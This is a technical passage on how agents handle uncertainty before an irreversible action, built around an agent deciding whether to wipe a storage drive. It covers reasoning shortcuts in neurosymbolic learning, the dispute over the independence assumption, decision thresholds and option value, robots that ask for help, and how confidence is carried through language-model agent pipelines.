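The tape and cloud copies still have probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.5, but the probability of at least one copy falls from 0.90 to 0.86, and the probability that a wipe is permissible falls from 0.787 to 0.75. The extra fact is *latent*, meaning it does not appear directly in any reading, so someone has to know that the job matters and estimate how often it runs.

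### Right answers from wrong facts

Dependence causes a different problem when a neural network learns facts from labels on the final answer. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights makes the car stop every time it should, so training doesn't correct the error. This reasoning shortcut becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle that may ignore red lights.

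The drive agent could learn a similar shortcut from audits that record only whether each wipe was permissible. Suppose its network learns to report busy drives as having no backup. The agent correctly refuses to wipe those drives as long as every wipe requires a backup. If the operator drops that requirement for temporary files, the agent starts wiping busy drives that hold temporary files.

Accuracy on the final answer doesn't reveal the problem. In one of Marconato and colleagues' tests, networks learned handwritten digits from selected sums that were enough to identify only the digit 0. DeepProbLog got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Its expected calibration error was 2% for the sums and 69% for the digits, so its confidence in the sums didn't reveal the digit errors either. On sums absent from training, its accuracy was close to zero.

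An engineer can look for shortcuts before training by checking whether the rules allow more than one mapping from inputs to facts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) does this only for one-to-one mappings, so its method could detect a swap of "idle" and "busy" but not a mapping that gives different things the same label. Marra and colleagues describe an extreme case of such a mapping. If the only rule is that the first two digits must add up to the third, a network can satisfy it by labeling every image 0.

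### The dispute over independence

Many neural logic systems predict each fact separately and multiply the probabilities. Researchers disagree about whether this *independence assumption* makes networks overconfident.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue against assuming that facts are independent in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. In their example, a traffic light's red and green lamps can't both be on. Training therefore pushes the product of the two probabilities toward zero, so the network has to become certain that one particular lamp is off, even if it has no evidence about which. It can't represent an even chance that only the red or only the green lamp is on. They proved more generally that a model that assumes independence can satisfy a rule with certainty only by becoming certain of enough facts to guarantee the rule, whatever the other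 facts are. For many rules, the possible solutions are also isolated from one another, so a network that has settled on a wrong one can't easily move to another.

A program can express doubt well by multiplying probabilities first and discarding the impossible worlds afterward. If each lamp has a 0.5 probability of being on, discarding "both on" leaves three worlds with a probability of one third each. Van Krieken and colleagues agree, but argue that training moves the probabilities away from 0.5, because the loss keeps falling until "both on" has a probability of zero before anything is discarded.

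Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blamed the way the 2024 paper had applied the method, because that paper's training loss used only examples that satisfied the rule. They repeated the traffic-light task with pairs of handwritten digits, using 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and included pairs that broke the rule. Such a pair must be two 1s, so it shows the network what a 1 looks like. The independent networks then identified almost every pair correctly. When the researchers removed the rule-breaking pairs, the networks predicted "both off" for everything. A network that assigned probabilities to all four combinations jointly also did badly, because it came to favor one permitted combination whatever the images showed.

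Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that this task has no reasoning shortcut once it includes rule-breaking pairs, so it can't show how independent models behave when there is one. They used a task called XOR, in which the label records only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. A model that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right. All 20 training runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them swapped 0 and 1 and were highly confident in the wrong digits.

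For the agent, the equivalent would be a pair of drives, 7 and 8, with training labels that record only whether exactly one is idle. A network that has swapped "idle" and "busy" gets every label right, and the agent then wipes the drive in use. If the label is "exactly one", a network aware of the ambiguity would divide its probability between two worlds:

| Drive 7 | Drive 8 | Probability that expresses the doubt | Independent facts at 0.5 each |
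|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Busy | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Busy | Idle | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Idle | Idle | 0 | 0.25 |
| Busy | Busy | 0 | 0.25 |

No independent model can produce the third column. If p and q are the probabilities that drives 7 and 8 are idle, the probability that exactly one is idle is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

This equals 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0, so the network can't match the label while remaining uncertain about either drive. If it assigns 0.5 to each, its output reflects the uncertainty about the drives but gives the known label a probability of only 0.5.

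The 2025 paper also has a general proof. For each true set of facts, the candidates are all the sets that the intended mapping or a shortcut could produce. An independent model can express every degree of doubt among the candidates only if there is just one, or if there are exactly two and they differ in a single fact. XOR doesn't meet this condition because its two candidates differ in both facts.

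However, the experiments show that removing the independence assumption isn't enough. The paper compares independent networks with a joint network and a sequential one, which predicts the second digit given the first. The special loss in the table rewards a network for spreading its probability evenly over all combinations that fit the label. Every version listed predicted more than 99% of the final labels correctly in both tasks.

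| Network and loss | Traffic lights: digits correct | Traffic lights: calibration error | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary loss | 99.9% | 0.2% | 55.0% |
| Sequential, ordinary loss | 99.9% | 0.1% | 55.0% |
| Sequential, special loss | 88.8% | 15.0% | 10.2% |
| Joint, special loss | 75.7% | 0.8% | 6.6% |

The sequential network needed the special loss to express doubt in the XOR task, but that loss made it worse at the traffic-light task, where the labels do determine the digits. Assuming independence is therefore a good choice when the labels determine every fact, as Faronius and Dos Martires found. It is unsafe when they don't, and an engineer can't tell which case applies from high accuracy on the labels.

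The two sides also disagree about what systems such as DeepProbLog can express. Faronius and Dos Martires point out that a full programming language can build any distribution from independent choices. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but note that it requires extra latent facts, which the fixed programs in standard benchmarks usually lack. Marra and colleagues took a similar position in November 2026. They call independence "a modelling choice" and list "symbolic concepts must be independent" among the field's misconceptions, since Markov logic and other graphical models let facts depend on one another directly. In their view, the results about shortcuts hold for models that impose independence but don't show a limit of neurosymbolic methods in general. An engineer who accepts a system's default of separate predictions is also choosing to assume independence.

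The independence assumption can also fail without any training problem. If a cropped screenshot shows "1 of 2 drives in use" but not which one, the right reading is again the third column of the drive table. A program that passes on a separate probability of 0.5 for each drive will give "both drives are idle" a probability of 0.25, even though the screenshot rules it out.

### Mixtures, ensembles and labels for the facts

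A *mixture* averages several models that each treat the facts as independent, but the facts can be dependent in the average. For the two drives, one model could be certain that only drive 7 is idle and the other that only drive 8 is. Their average gives each of those two worlds a probability of 0.5 and the other two worlds zero. In a logic program, a single latent fact with a probability of 0.5 can select between the two models. The agent would then compute a probability of 0.5 that drive 7 is idle and refuse to wipe it. According to the 2024 paper by van Krieken and colleagues, the number of models needed to represent uncertainty over all the worlds a rule allows can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

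BEARS, the method in Marconato and colleagues' paper, trains a small ensemble of networks one after another, rewarding each for predicting the final labels and for disagreeing with the earlier networks about the facts. If the labels determine a fact, the networks have to agree on it to predict the labels correctly. Where a shortcut exists, they can learn different mappings, and averaging their predictions then lowers confidence in the facts.

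The table shows DeepProbLog's expected calibration error for the facts. The driving task uses dashboard-camera images.

| Task | DeepProbLog alone | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from selected sums | 69% | 64% | 37% |
| Objects in driving scenes | 84% | 79% | 58% |

The ordinary ensemble improved little because nothing in its training made the networks choose different mappings that fit the rules. BEARS did much better, but errors of 37% and 58% are still far too large for an agent to rely on comparing the probabilities with a cut-off of 0.90. BEARS also increased the calibration error for the sums from 2% to 9%. The disagreement among its networks is more useful for identifying which facts to check. The experiments used 5 to 10 networks, and training time grows in proportion to their number.

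Labeling the facts themselves is the most reliable remedy, but it is expensive. Marconato and colleagues used BEARS to choose which objects to label in a task with simple colored shapes. With 50 labels, the network identified more than 90% of the facts correctly. When they chose objects at random or by the ordinary network's confidence, accuracy leveled off at about 75%. In the two-drive example, checking one drive's process list would be enough to tell the correct mapping from the swapped one.

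## Deciding whether to act, check again or refuse

The probability that drive 7 meets all three conditions for a wipe is 0.787 if the facts are independent, and at most 0.90 however they depend on one another. Whether that is high enough depends on the benefit of a correct wipe and the harm of a wrong one.

### A threshold from the payoffs

Suppose a correct wipe gains 5, a wrong one loses 100, and leaving the drive alone gives 0. The units could be hours of staff time. If p is the probability that the wipe is permissible, its expected value is

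5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100

This is positive only if p is above 100/105, or about 0.952. With a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is L / (G + L), which depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A threshold of 0.90 would be right if the loss were nine times the gain, but here it is 20 times.

At a probability of 0.787, wiping has an expected value of −17.4, so the agent should leave the drive alone. Even at 0.90, the most favorable case, the expected value is −5.5. The agent can therefore rule out an immediate wipe without knowing how the facts depend on one another.

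The payoffs are also estimates, and the loss of 100 is an average. After a wrong wipe, the operator loses some time restoring the data if a good backup exists, but may lose all of it if one doesn't. At 0.787, wiping would be worthwhile only if the average loss were below 18.4, so an operator who is unsure whether it is 50 or 500 can still be sure not to wipe.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent can check all three conditions perfectly, but doing so reduces its payoff by 1. It wipes the drive only if all three hold, so the expected value is 5 × 0.787 − 1, or about 2.9. Without the check, the best choice is to leave the drive alone, which gives 0. The *value of information* is the gain from deciding after the check instead of before it, which is 3.9 here before subtracting the 1 for the check.

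| Probability that the wipe is permissible | Wipe now | Leave alone | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −89.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.787 | −17.4 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.98 | 2.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 0.995 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.0 |

Checking is the best choice for any probability between 0.20 and 0.99. Having a check that uses few resources therefore raises the threshold for an immediate wipe from 0.952 to 0.99.

A check has no value if none of its possible results would change the decision. Confirming only that drive 7 has a good backup raises the probability to 0.874, which is still too low to justify wiping it. Confirming the "scratch" label as well raises it to 0.95, but wiping still has an expected value of −0.25. The agent should therefore plan to check all three facts or none. If it can check each fact separately for a third of the penalty, it should start with the backup, which is the most likely to fail,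 and stop at the first failure. That lowers the average penalty from 1 to 0.91.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. The threshold of 0.952 corresponds to odds of 20, and drive 7 starts at odds of 3.7, so a successful check must have a likelihood ratio of at least 5.4 to justify a wipe. If a check succeeds for 99% of the drives that qualify and 5% of those that don't, a success has a likelihood ratio of 19.8 and raises the probability to 0.986. At a cost of 1, running this check has an expected value of 1.8. A second screenshot of the same console probably wouldn't reach 5.4, because it would repeat most of the first one's errors.

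### Option value

The same reasoning applies when the agent can learn something just by waiting, for example because a test restore is due tomorrow. Economists developed this reasoning for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced what is now called *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying commitment to an irreversible action.

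Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version of the model. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now or later, but can't restore it after developing it. The present benefits are known and the future ones are uncertain. If the planner will learn nothing before the later decision, the future value of waiting is the average benefit of developing later or of preserving, whichever is higher. If the planner will learn the true benefits first, the future value of waiting is the average benefit of making the better choice in each case. This value is at least as high as the value without learning, and the difference is the option value. Developing now has the same value either way, because later information can't change the outcome. The possibility of learning can therefore only favor waiting, even for a planner who isn't averse to risk.

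For a drive with a probability of 0.98, the two quantities are:

- Wait without learning, then wipe: 105 × 0.98 − 100 = 2.9
- Wait, learn the truth, then wipe only if permissible: 5 × 0.98 = 4.9

The option value is 2.0. A wipe today has a positive expected value, but the agent should wait unless the loss from delay exceeds 2.0.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish option value from the ordinary value of information, which also allows that acting now may be best. If a day's delay means a loss of 3, the agent should wipe the drive today, and the information is worth nothing to it even though the option value is still 2.0. Investment theory also uses "option value" for a different quantity. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures only the value of learning if one preserves, whereas Dixit and Pindyck's option value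 measures the net value of preserving.

The effect can be large enough to change a decision. Fisher and Hanemann give the partly hypothetical example of a mountain tract in Mexico with a wild relative of corn that might help breeders. Future benefits average $3.111 billion with development and $0.763 billion with preservation. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so the planner should wait unless the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

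The model assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If no one will ever test the backup of drive 7, waiting has no option value. The result also holds most firmly for all-or-nothing choices, such as wiping one drive. When the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much capital a firm installs, learning can sometimes favor a larger commitment now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, review the conditions and argue that real exceptions arise only in rather special cases.

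### When delay cannot be undone

So far, leaving drive 7 alone has had a value of 0. Suppose instead that if the agent leaves it alone, the company's storage will fill up tonight and crash a service, an outcome with a value of −30. Wiping the drive still has an expected value of −17.4, but that is now better than leaving it alone, and the threshold for wiping falls from 0.952 to 0.667. A perfect check that finishes in time is better still, at −3.5. If the check would finish too late, the agent should wipe the drive.

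Narain and colleagues define the irreversibility effect in terms of flexibility. The more a decision-maker can expect to learn, the more its first decision should favor the choice that leaves more options open later. Sometimes that choice is to act, as when a car brakes for what may be only a shadow. The car can speed up again afterward, but if it keeps going, it may soon be unable to stop in time.

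Suppose a needless hard stop counts as a loss of 1 and hitting a person as a loss of 1,000. Braking that would prevent a collision is worthwhile if the collision's probability is above about 0.001. Now suppose the probability is 0.05 and the car waits one second to make sure. At best, waiting avoids a needless stop, which reduces the expected loss by 0.95. If the delay makes half of the avoidable collisions unavoidable, it increases the expected loss by 0.05 × 500 = 25. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was a check of this kind.

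Deciding whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile is harder because neither launching nor waiting can always be undone. Launching uses up an interceptor and may destroy the wrong object, while waiting may let the missile through. Neither choice should be the general default, so the designer has to compare the value of another measurement with how much the delay reduces the chance of interception.

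### Refusing to answer, and repeated checks

C. K. Chow's 1970 rule specifies when a classifier should refuse to answer. A correct answer carries a penalty of 0, an error 1 and a refusal t. The expected penalty is lowest if the classifier answers only when the most probable label has a probability of at least 1 − t. This rule also gives the lowest possible error rate for any given refusal rate.

To apply the rule to the drive, we can define each outcome's loss as the best payoff, 5, minus that outcome's payoff. A refusal then has a loss of 5 and a wrong wipe has a loss of 105, so t is 5/105 and the threshold is again 0.952. Chow's rule requires correct probabilities and treats a refusal as final.

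Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, covers the case in which the agent can keep checking. The agent multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive results and stops when the product reaches an upper or a lower limit. If α is the tolerable share of bad drives that pass and β the tolerable share of good drives that fail, the limits are approximately

upper = (1 − β) / α, lower = β / (1 − α)

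With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the thresholds are 95 and 0.051. Suppose the agent restores a random file at each step, which works 90% of the time on a good drive and 30% of the time on a bad one. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and each failure divides it by 7. The agent would accept the drive after five successes in a row and refuse it after two failures in a row. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

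The guarantee assumes that the results are independent given the drive's state. Repeated readings of one faulty console are not. If each had a ratio of 9, as in the earlier example, the test would pass the limit of 95 at the third "idle", although the true ratio would still be below 11.5. The drive's state also has to stay the same during the test. A drive that was idle at the first check may be in use by the fifth, so the agent should leave the "idle" check until last and lock the drive if it can.

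### Choosing from an interval

Belief functions and credal methods give an interval instead of one probability. If the whole interval is below the threshold, as with drive 7's range of 0.77 to 0.90, the choice is clear. If the interval contains the threshold, the agent needs another rule. Shafer's theory originally had no formal procedure for decisions. Thomas Strat was perhaps the first to notice this, according to *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018).

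Suppose new checks have established that another drive, drive 9, is idle and backed up, so that only its label is in doubt. The evidence puts a mass of 0.93 on "scratch" and 0.07 on ignorance. The belief in "scratch" is 0.93 and its plausibility is 1.00, so the expected value of a wipe lies between −2.4 and 5. Three rules are common:

- *Lower bound:* assume the least favorable probability, which here is the belief.
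- *Hurwicz:* take a weighted average of the worst and best expected values. The weight on the worst one expresses pessimism.
- *Pignistic:* divide the mass on ignorance equally among the labels and use the result as an ordinary probability.

| Rule | Expected value of wiping | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | −2.4 | Leave alone |
| Hurwicz, weight of 0.7 on the worst case | −0.1 | Leave alone |
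| Hurwicz, weight of 0.5 | 1.3 | Wipe |
| Pignistic, two labels | 1.3 | Wipe |
| Pignistic, five labels | −0.9 | Leave alone |

The last two rows use the same evidence. With only "scratch" and "live" on the list, half of the 0.07 goes to "scratch", giving it a probability of 0.965. If the programmer divides "live" into four kinds of drive, "scratch" gets a fifth, and its probability falls to 0.944. The main objection to the pignistic rule is that a decision to destroy data shouldn't depend on how finely someone divided the other labels.

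Smets's argument for the rule rests on linearity. If a coin flip decides which of two bodies of evidence an agent will have, the agent's betting probability before the flip should be the average of the two probabilities it would have afterward. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* reports that Smets derived this requirement from maximizing expected utility, and that the pignistic formula follows from linearity. *A Distance-Based Decision in the Credal Level* (2015) describes the next step, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under the resulting probabilities.

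Smets also insisted on keeping the masses until a decision has to be made. For drive 7, combining the camera's and inventory's masses with Dempster's rule and then converting the result to probabilities gives "scratch" a probability of 0.852. Converting each source first and then multiplying the probabilities gives 0.881, which is higher because early conversion treats part of each source's ignorance as evidence for "scratch".

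The objection to the Hurwicz rule is that no data can show which weight is right. Here, any weight below 0.68 leads to a wipe and any weight above it to a refusal, so whoever sets the weight effectively makes the decision.

The lower-bound rule avoids that choice, but it considers only the worst case, so an agent that knows nothing will refuse however large the possible gain. The rule is also less safe than it looks, because a low base rate can make the probability lower than the belief, as it did for drive 7.

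For a wipe that can wait, the lower bound is still the most sensible of the three rules, since a mistaken refusal has a loss of 5 and a mistaken wipe a loss of 100. But when the rules disagree, another check is often better than following any of them. A perfect check of drive 9's label, with a loss of 1 for checking, would be worth at least 3.65 even under the least favorable probability.

### A planner that looks again

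In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, Wu and Yu built a complete system that checks again when its perception is uncertain. A neural network takes an image of objects on a table and outputs a probability for each relation, such as "block A is on block B". The planner accepts a relation as true if its probability is above a threshold, usually 0.7, and as false if it is below 0.3. If an important relation has a probability between the two thresholds, the simulated robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then looks again.

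The network was only moderately accurate on its 10,047 simulated scenes. Wu and Yu report an overall precision (the share of predicted relations that are true) of 0.58 and recall (the share of true relations that the network finds) of 0.65. They report an overall F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 0.68, but these values give 0.61. For "on", the relation that matters most in stacking, precision was 0.48, so more than half of the predicted cases were false.

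The planner did much better than these figures suggest. It ran each of three tasks 50 times. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, which allow for the small number of trials.

| Task | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stack | 94% | 84–98% |
| Deep stack | 90% | 79–96% |
| Clear one object and stack others | 88% | 76–94% |

Looking again raised the average success rate from 86.0% to 90.7%, and from 78% to 88% on a harder set of household objects. If the trials were independent and both versions had the same number, the margins of error are about 7 points for the first gain and 15 for the second, so both results are compatible with no benefit. Wu and Yu report significant gains from paired tests, but their interval for the three main tasks, 2.1 to 17.9 points, is centered on 10 points instead of the average gain of 4.7. Two comparison planners with perfect information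 about the same household objects scored 94% and 86%, which also suggests a good deal of noise.

The choice of threshold had a visible effect:

| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 82.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Extra looks per trial | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Wu and Yu also derive an optimal threshold of 0.73 from curves fitted to success and planning time. But their approximate formula, 1/b with b = 4.73, gives 0.21, and maximizing the fitted curves directly gives about 0.37, so only the table supports a threshold of 0.7.

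That threshold can't simply be reused for wiping drives. The success rate counts both refusals and wrong actions as failures. This is reasonable for stacking, where a robot can usually pick up a misplaced block, but the drive's payoffs could reverse the ranking of the thresholds. Suppose every failure at 0.7 were a wrong action and every failure at 0.9 were a refusal. The average value per trial would then be −4.8 at 0.7 and 3.9 at 0.9. The real split between refusals and wrong actions is probably less extreme, but an engineer would have to measure it before choosing a threshold.

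A threshold of 0.7 is right for a single fact if a mistake loses 2.3 times what a success gains. The wipe also needs three facts to be true, and three independent facts at 0.7 have a joint probability of only 0.34. For the joint probability to reach 0.952, each fact would need a probability of about 0.984. Thresholds this high require precise calibration. The network's expected calibration error was 0.073, which is good for many purposes but larger than the 0.048 chance of error that the drive's payoffs allow.

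### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also ask a person what to do. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then keeps every option whose score is high enough. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

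For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by the correct step with the lowest confidence, so the guarantee covers the whole task. They used 400 calibration scenarios, and the method needed 10–24% less help than the alternatives they tested.

The guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly and that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. Like other conformal guarantees, it holds on average, so tasks the robot does without help can fail more often than the target suggests. Perception is another weak point because the language model receives a text description of the scene, which in some setups comes from an object detector. If the detector mistakes the metal bowl for a second plastic one, nothing in the description indicates the danger.

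Later systems address some of these problems. *CoFineLLM*, a 2025 method, fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets, so the robot asks less often. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whichever step it chooses. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and has a vision-language model compare descriptions of the outcomes with the instruction. If one outcome fits, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls, and later learns from the correction.

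This separates doubt about the instruction from inability to carry it out, since a verbal answer can resolve only the doubt. In the cup-sorting task, people had to control the robot for 6% of time steps, compared with 10% when a person decided when to step in and 16% when disagreement among networks triggered the request. But Yuan and colleagues aimed for only 85% coverage and had 40 test cases per task. If 34 of 40 sets contain the right options, the true rate could be anywhere from 71% to 93%.

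In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate directly on whether tasks succeed. Their simulated robot arm predicts how far each planned movement will differ from an expert's and asks for help when the prediction exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run complete calibration tasks with each candidate value and count the failures. They keep the candidates whose failure counts are low enough to rule out an excessive failure rate, after correcting for testing many candidates, and choose the one at which the arm asks for help least often.

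The system met 11 of its 12 targets, but the targets were success rates of only 35–80%. Averaged over the four task suites, it asked for help at 21–49% of decision points, depending on the underlying model. With one of the models, success averaged 62.8% without help, 65.5% with help at random moments and 72.0% with the same amount of help at moments the system chose.

The drive agent would need a much stricter target. If the engineer were choosing among 20 candidate thresholds, this procedure would require at least 123 calibration tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that no more than 4.8% of the agent's wipes are wrong. Each failure would also destroy data, so the engineer would have to run the tasks on disposable copies and then show that the copies resemble real drives.

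Human approval is a fallible check. Suppose drive 7's owner approves 99% of permissible wipes and, out of habit or haste, 20% of impermissible ones. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 4.95, which raises the probability that the wipe is permissible from 0.787 to 0.948, just below the threshold of 0.952. If the request included the result of a test restore and a current list of processes, the owner would be more likely to spot impermissible wipes.

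## Carrying uncertainty through language-model agents

An agent built on a language model stores most of its information as sentences. It gets this information from screenshots, documents and *tools*, which are programs the model can call, such as a file search or a wipe command. It writes its conclusions into a memory file or into its *context*, the text the model receives as input at each step. The sentence "Drive 7 is backed up" looks the same there whether a backup program printed it or the model inferred it from a green tick or just assumed it.

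Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that once an agent acts on a doubtful conclusion, that conclusion joins the history it reasons from. If the conclusion is wrong, the mistake then constrains later steps as if it were part of the environment. A failed action can also enter the history as a success. If a command to create an archive folder fails but the agent notes "archive folder created", its next command may try to move files to a folder that doesn't exist.

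### Four handoffs to a deletion

Suppose the drive agent has a vision-language model that reads the console, a memory, a planner and a tool that wipes drives. At 10:15 the vision-language model reads a display that last refreshed at 10:02 and assigns "backed up" a probability of 0.90.

| Handoff | What the next component receives | What it no longer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader to context | "Backup status: OK" | The 0.90, the alternatives and the time of the last refresh |
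| Context to memory | "Drive 7 is backed up" | That the source was a screen and not a test restore |
| Memory to planner | "Drive 7 meets all three conditions" | Which condition is least certain |
| Planner to wipe tool | `wipe(drive=7, confirmed=true)` | Any sign of doubt |

The tool checks that drive 7 exists and that "confirmed" is true, then deletes the data. No component malfunctions and the first reading is calibrated, but the probability that the wipe is permissible is only 0.787.

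A model that is almost evenly split between two drives can produce exactly the same tool call as one that is nearly certain. A complete call looks executable and a filled-in form looks validated, so later components rely on them more than the evidence justifies. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect *confidence laundering*.

When Shi and colleagues passed an uncertainty signal along with the result, the next component was less overconfident for every model they tested. This doesn't show that the models made better decisions, because a model can become less confident in right and wrong results alike.

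A number can also survive the handoff and still mislead. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey from April, describe three ways this happens:

- *Semantic drift:* the number changes meaning when a component converts it. One model writes 0.90 as "very likely", and the next reads "very likely" as 0.99.
- *Object drift:* a later component applies the number to a different question. The probability that the console shows "OK" becomes the probability that someone can restore the data.
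- *Role mismatch:* a component uses the number for a more serious decision than it can support. A score that was good enough to rank drives for inspection becomes permission to wipe one.

Recalibrating the screen reader would not prevent any of these. The survey also notes that researchers have studied uncertainty within a single model request much more than how it passes between components, and have studied its effects on people and organizations least.

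### Asking the model or sampling it

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to carry because it is already text and works with any model, but its calibration varies widely, as the tests on images showed.

*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The software groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates

H = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

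where p(c) is the probability of meaning c, which the software can estimate from the share of answers in that group. Suppose the screen reader describes drive 7's backup ten times. If seven answers mean "good", two mean "failed" and one means "can't tell", the entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten mean "good" in different words, it is zero. It is also zero if the model misreads the same icon ten times, so low entropy is not evidence that the icon means what the model thinks it means.

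Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, tested how well several uncertainty measures separate right from wrong answers by question-answering agents that look up facts. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, semantic entropy from ten sampled runs had an AUROC of 0.753. The average improbability of the words in a single answer, which needs only one run, reached 0.704. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, semantic entropy reached 0.692 and a simpler entropy that ignores meaning reached 0.694.

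Actions are harder to group than answers. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. Commands to wipe drive 7 and drive 8 differ by one character but erase different drives. Wiping a drive through the console looks quite different from wiping it through the command line, but the result is the same.

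### Adding up uncertainty over several steps

SAUP, a method from 2024, combines the uncertainties of all the steps in a run, giving more weight to steps where the agent's reasoning has drifted from the task or doesn't fit what it has observed. As a simplified example, suppose four steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. Their plain average is 0.225. If the third step gets three times the weight of the others because it contradicts the console, the average rises to 0.35.

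Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, object that SAUP needs correct answers from the domain where it will be used to learn its weights. To apply SAUP to the drive agent, someone would first have to establish whether each wipe in a set of past runs was right.

Their own method, UProp, separates a step's own uncertainty from the uncertainty it inherits. For two steps Y₁ and Y₂, the total uncertainty of the second is

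H(Y₂) = H(Y₂ | Y₁) + I(Y₁; Y₂)

Here H(Y₂ | Y₁) is the uncertainty that remains once the first decision is fixed, and I(Y₁; Y₂) is the mutual information between the two decisions. Suppose an agent reads an ambiguous cleanup ticket as "drive 7" with probability 0.7 and "drive 8" with probability 0.3, then always proposes to wipe the drive it has chosen. The second step has no uncertainty of its own, so a measure of that step alone is zero. The inherited uncertainty is 0.88 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the ticket.

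Calculating this exactly would mean continuing the run from every alternative at every step, so the number of runs would grow exponentially. UProp instead samples several alternatives at each step and follows one. It estimates the inherited part from how much the alternatives at an earlier step differed from the one it followed.

The weakness of this shortcut is that a later step inherits the same uncertainty whether or not it depended on the earlier choice, because the final formula contains only the distances between the earlier alternatives. For example, doubt about how to word a log entry would count against wiping a drive as much as doubt about which drive to wipe.

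UProp also assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine what it observes next. The method therefore measures the agent's uncertainty about what to do, but not noise in the world. If the console is stale, every sampled run shows the same wrong status, so the runs agree.

In Duan and colleagues' tests on operating-system tasks and multi-step questions, UProp's AUROC was 2.3% to 11% higher than that of single-answer methods whose scores were combined over the steps. The models included GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. The *LProp* paper later tested UProp and SAUP on two smaller models and four sets of questions. UProp's AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.65 and SAUP's from 0.37 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The developers of a competing method ran those later tests and used artificial handoffs instead of interactive tasks, so the results mainly show that neither method's performance carries over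 reliably to new settings.

A score calculated after the run finishes comes too late to inform the decision to wipe. The agent would have to stop before the wipe command, sample alternative versions of the run up to that point without executing any of them, and calculate the score before continuing.

### Keeping confidence in memory

AUQ, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses uncertainty to change what the agent does. At each step the model writes an action, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short explanation of its doubts. All three stay in memory along with the observation. At a later step the model can then read "Drive 7 seems to be backed up; confidence 0.7; the console may be stale", whereas an ordinary agent would have kept only the conclusion.

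If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent discards the proposed action and generates several new proposals, usually three, each addressing the written doubts. An action's score is the sum of the confidences of the proposals that recommend it, divided by the total number of proposals. Suppose two proposals recommend a test restore, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and one recommends the wipe, with a confidence of 0.95. The test restore scores 0.50 and the wipe 0.32, so the agent tests the backup even though the wipe had the highest single confidence. If the best score is still below the threshold, the agent reloads its full history and tries again.

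Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent does chores through text commands, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Version | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Confidence in memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Thinking again only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
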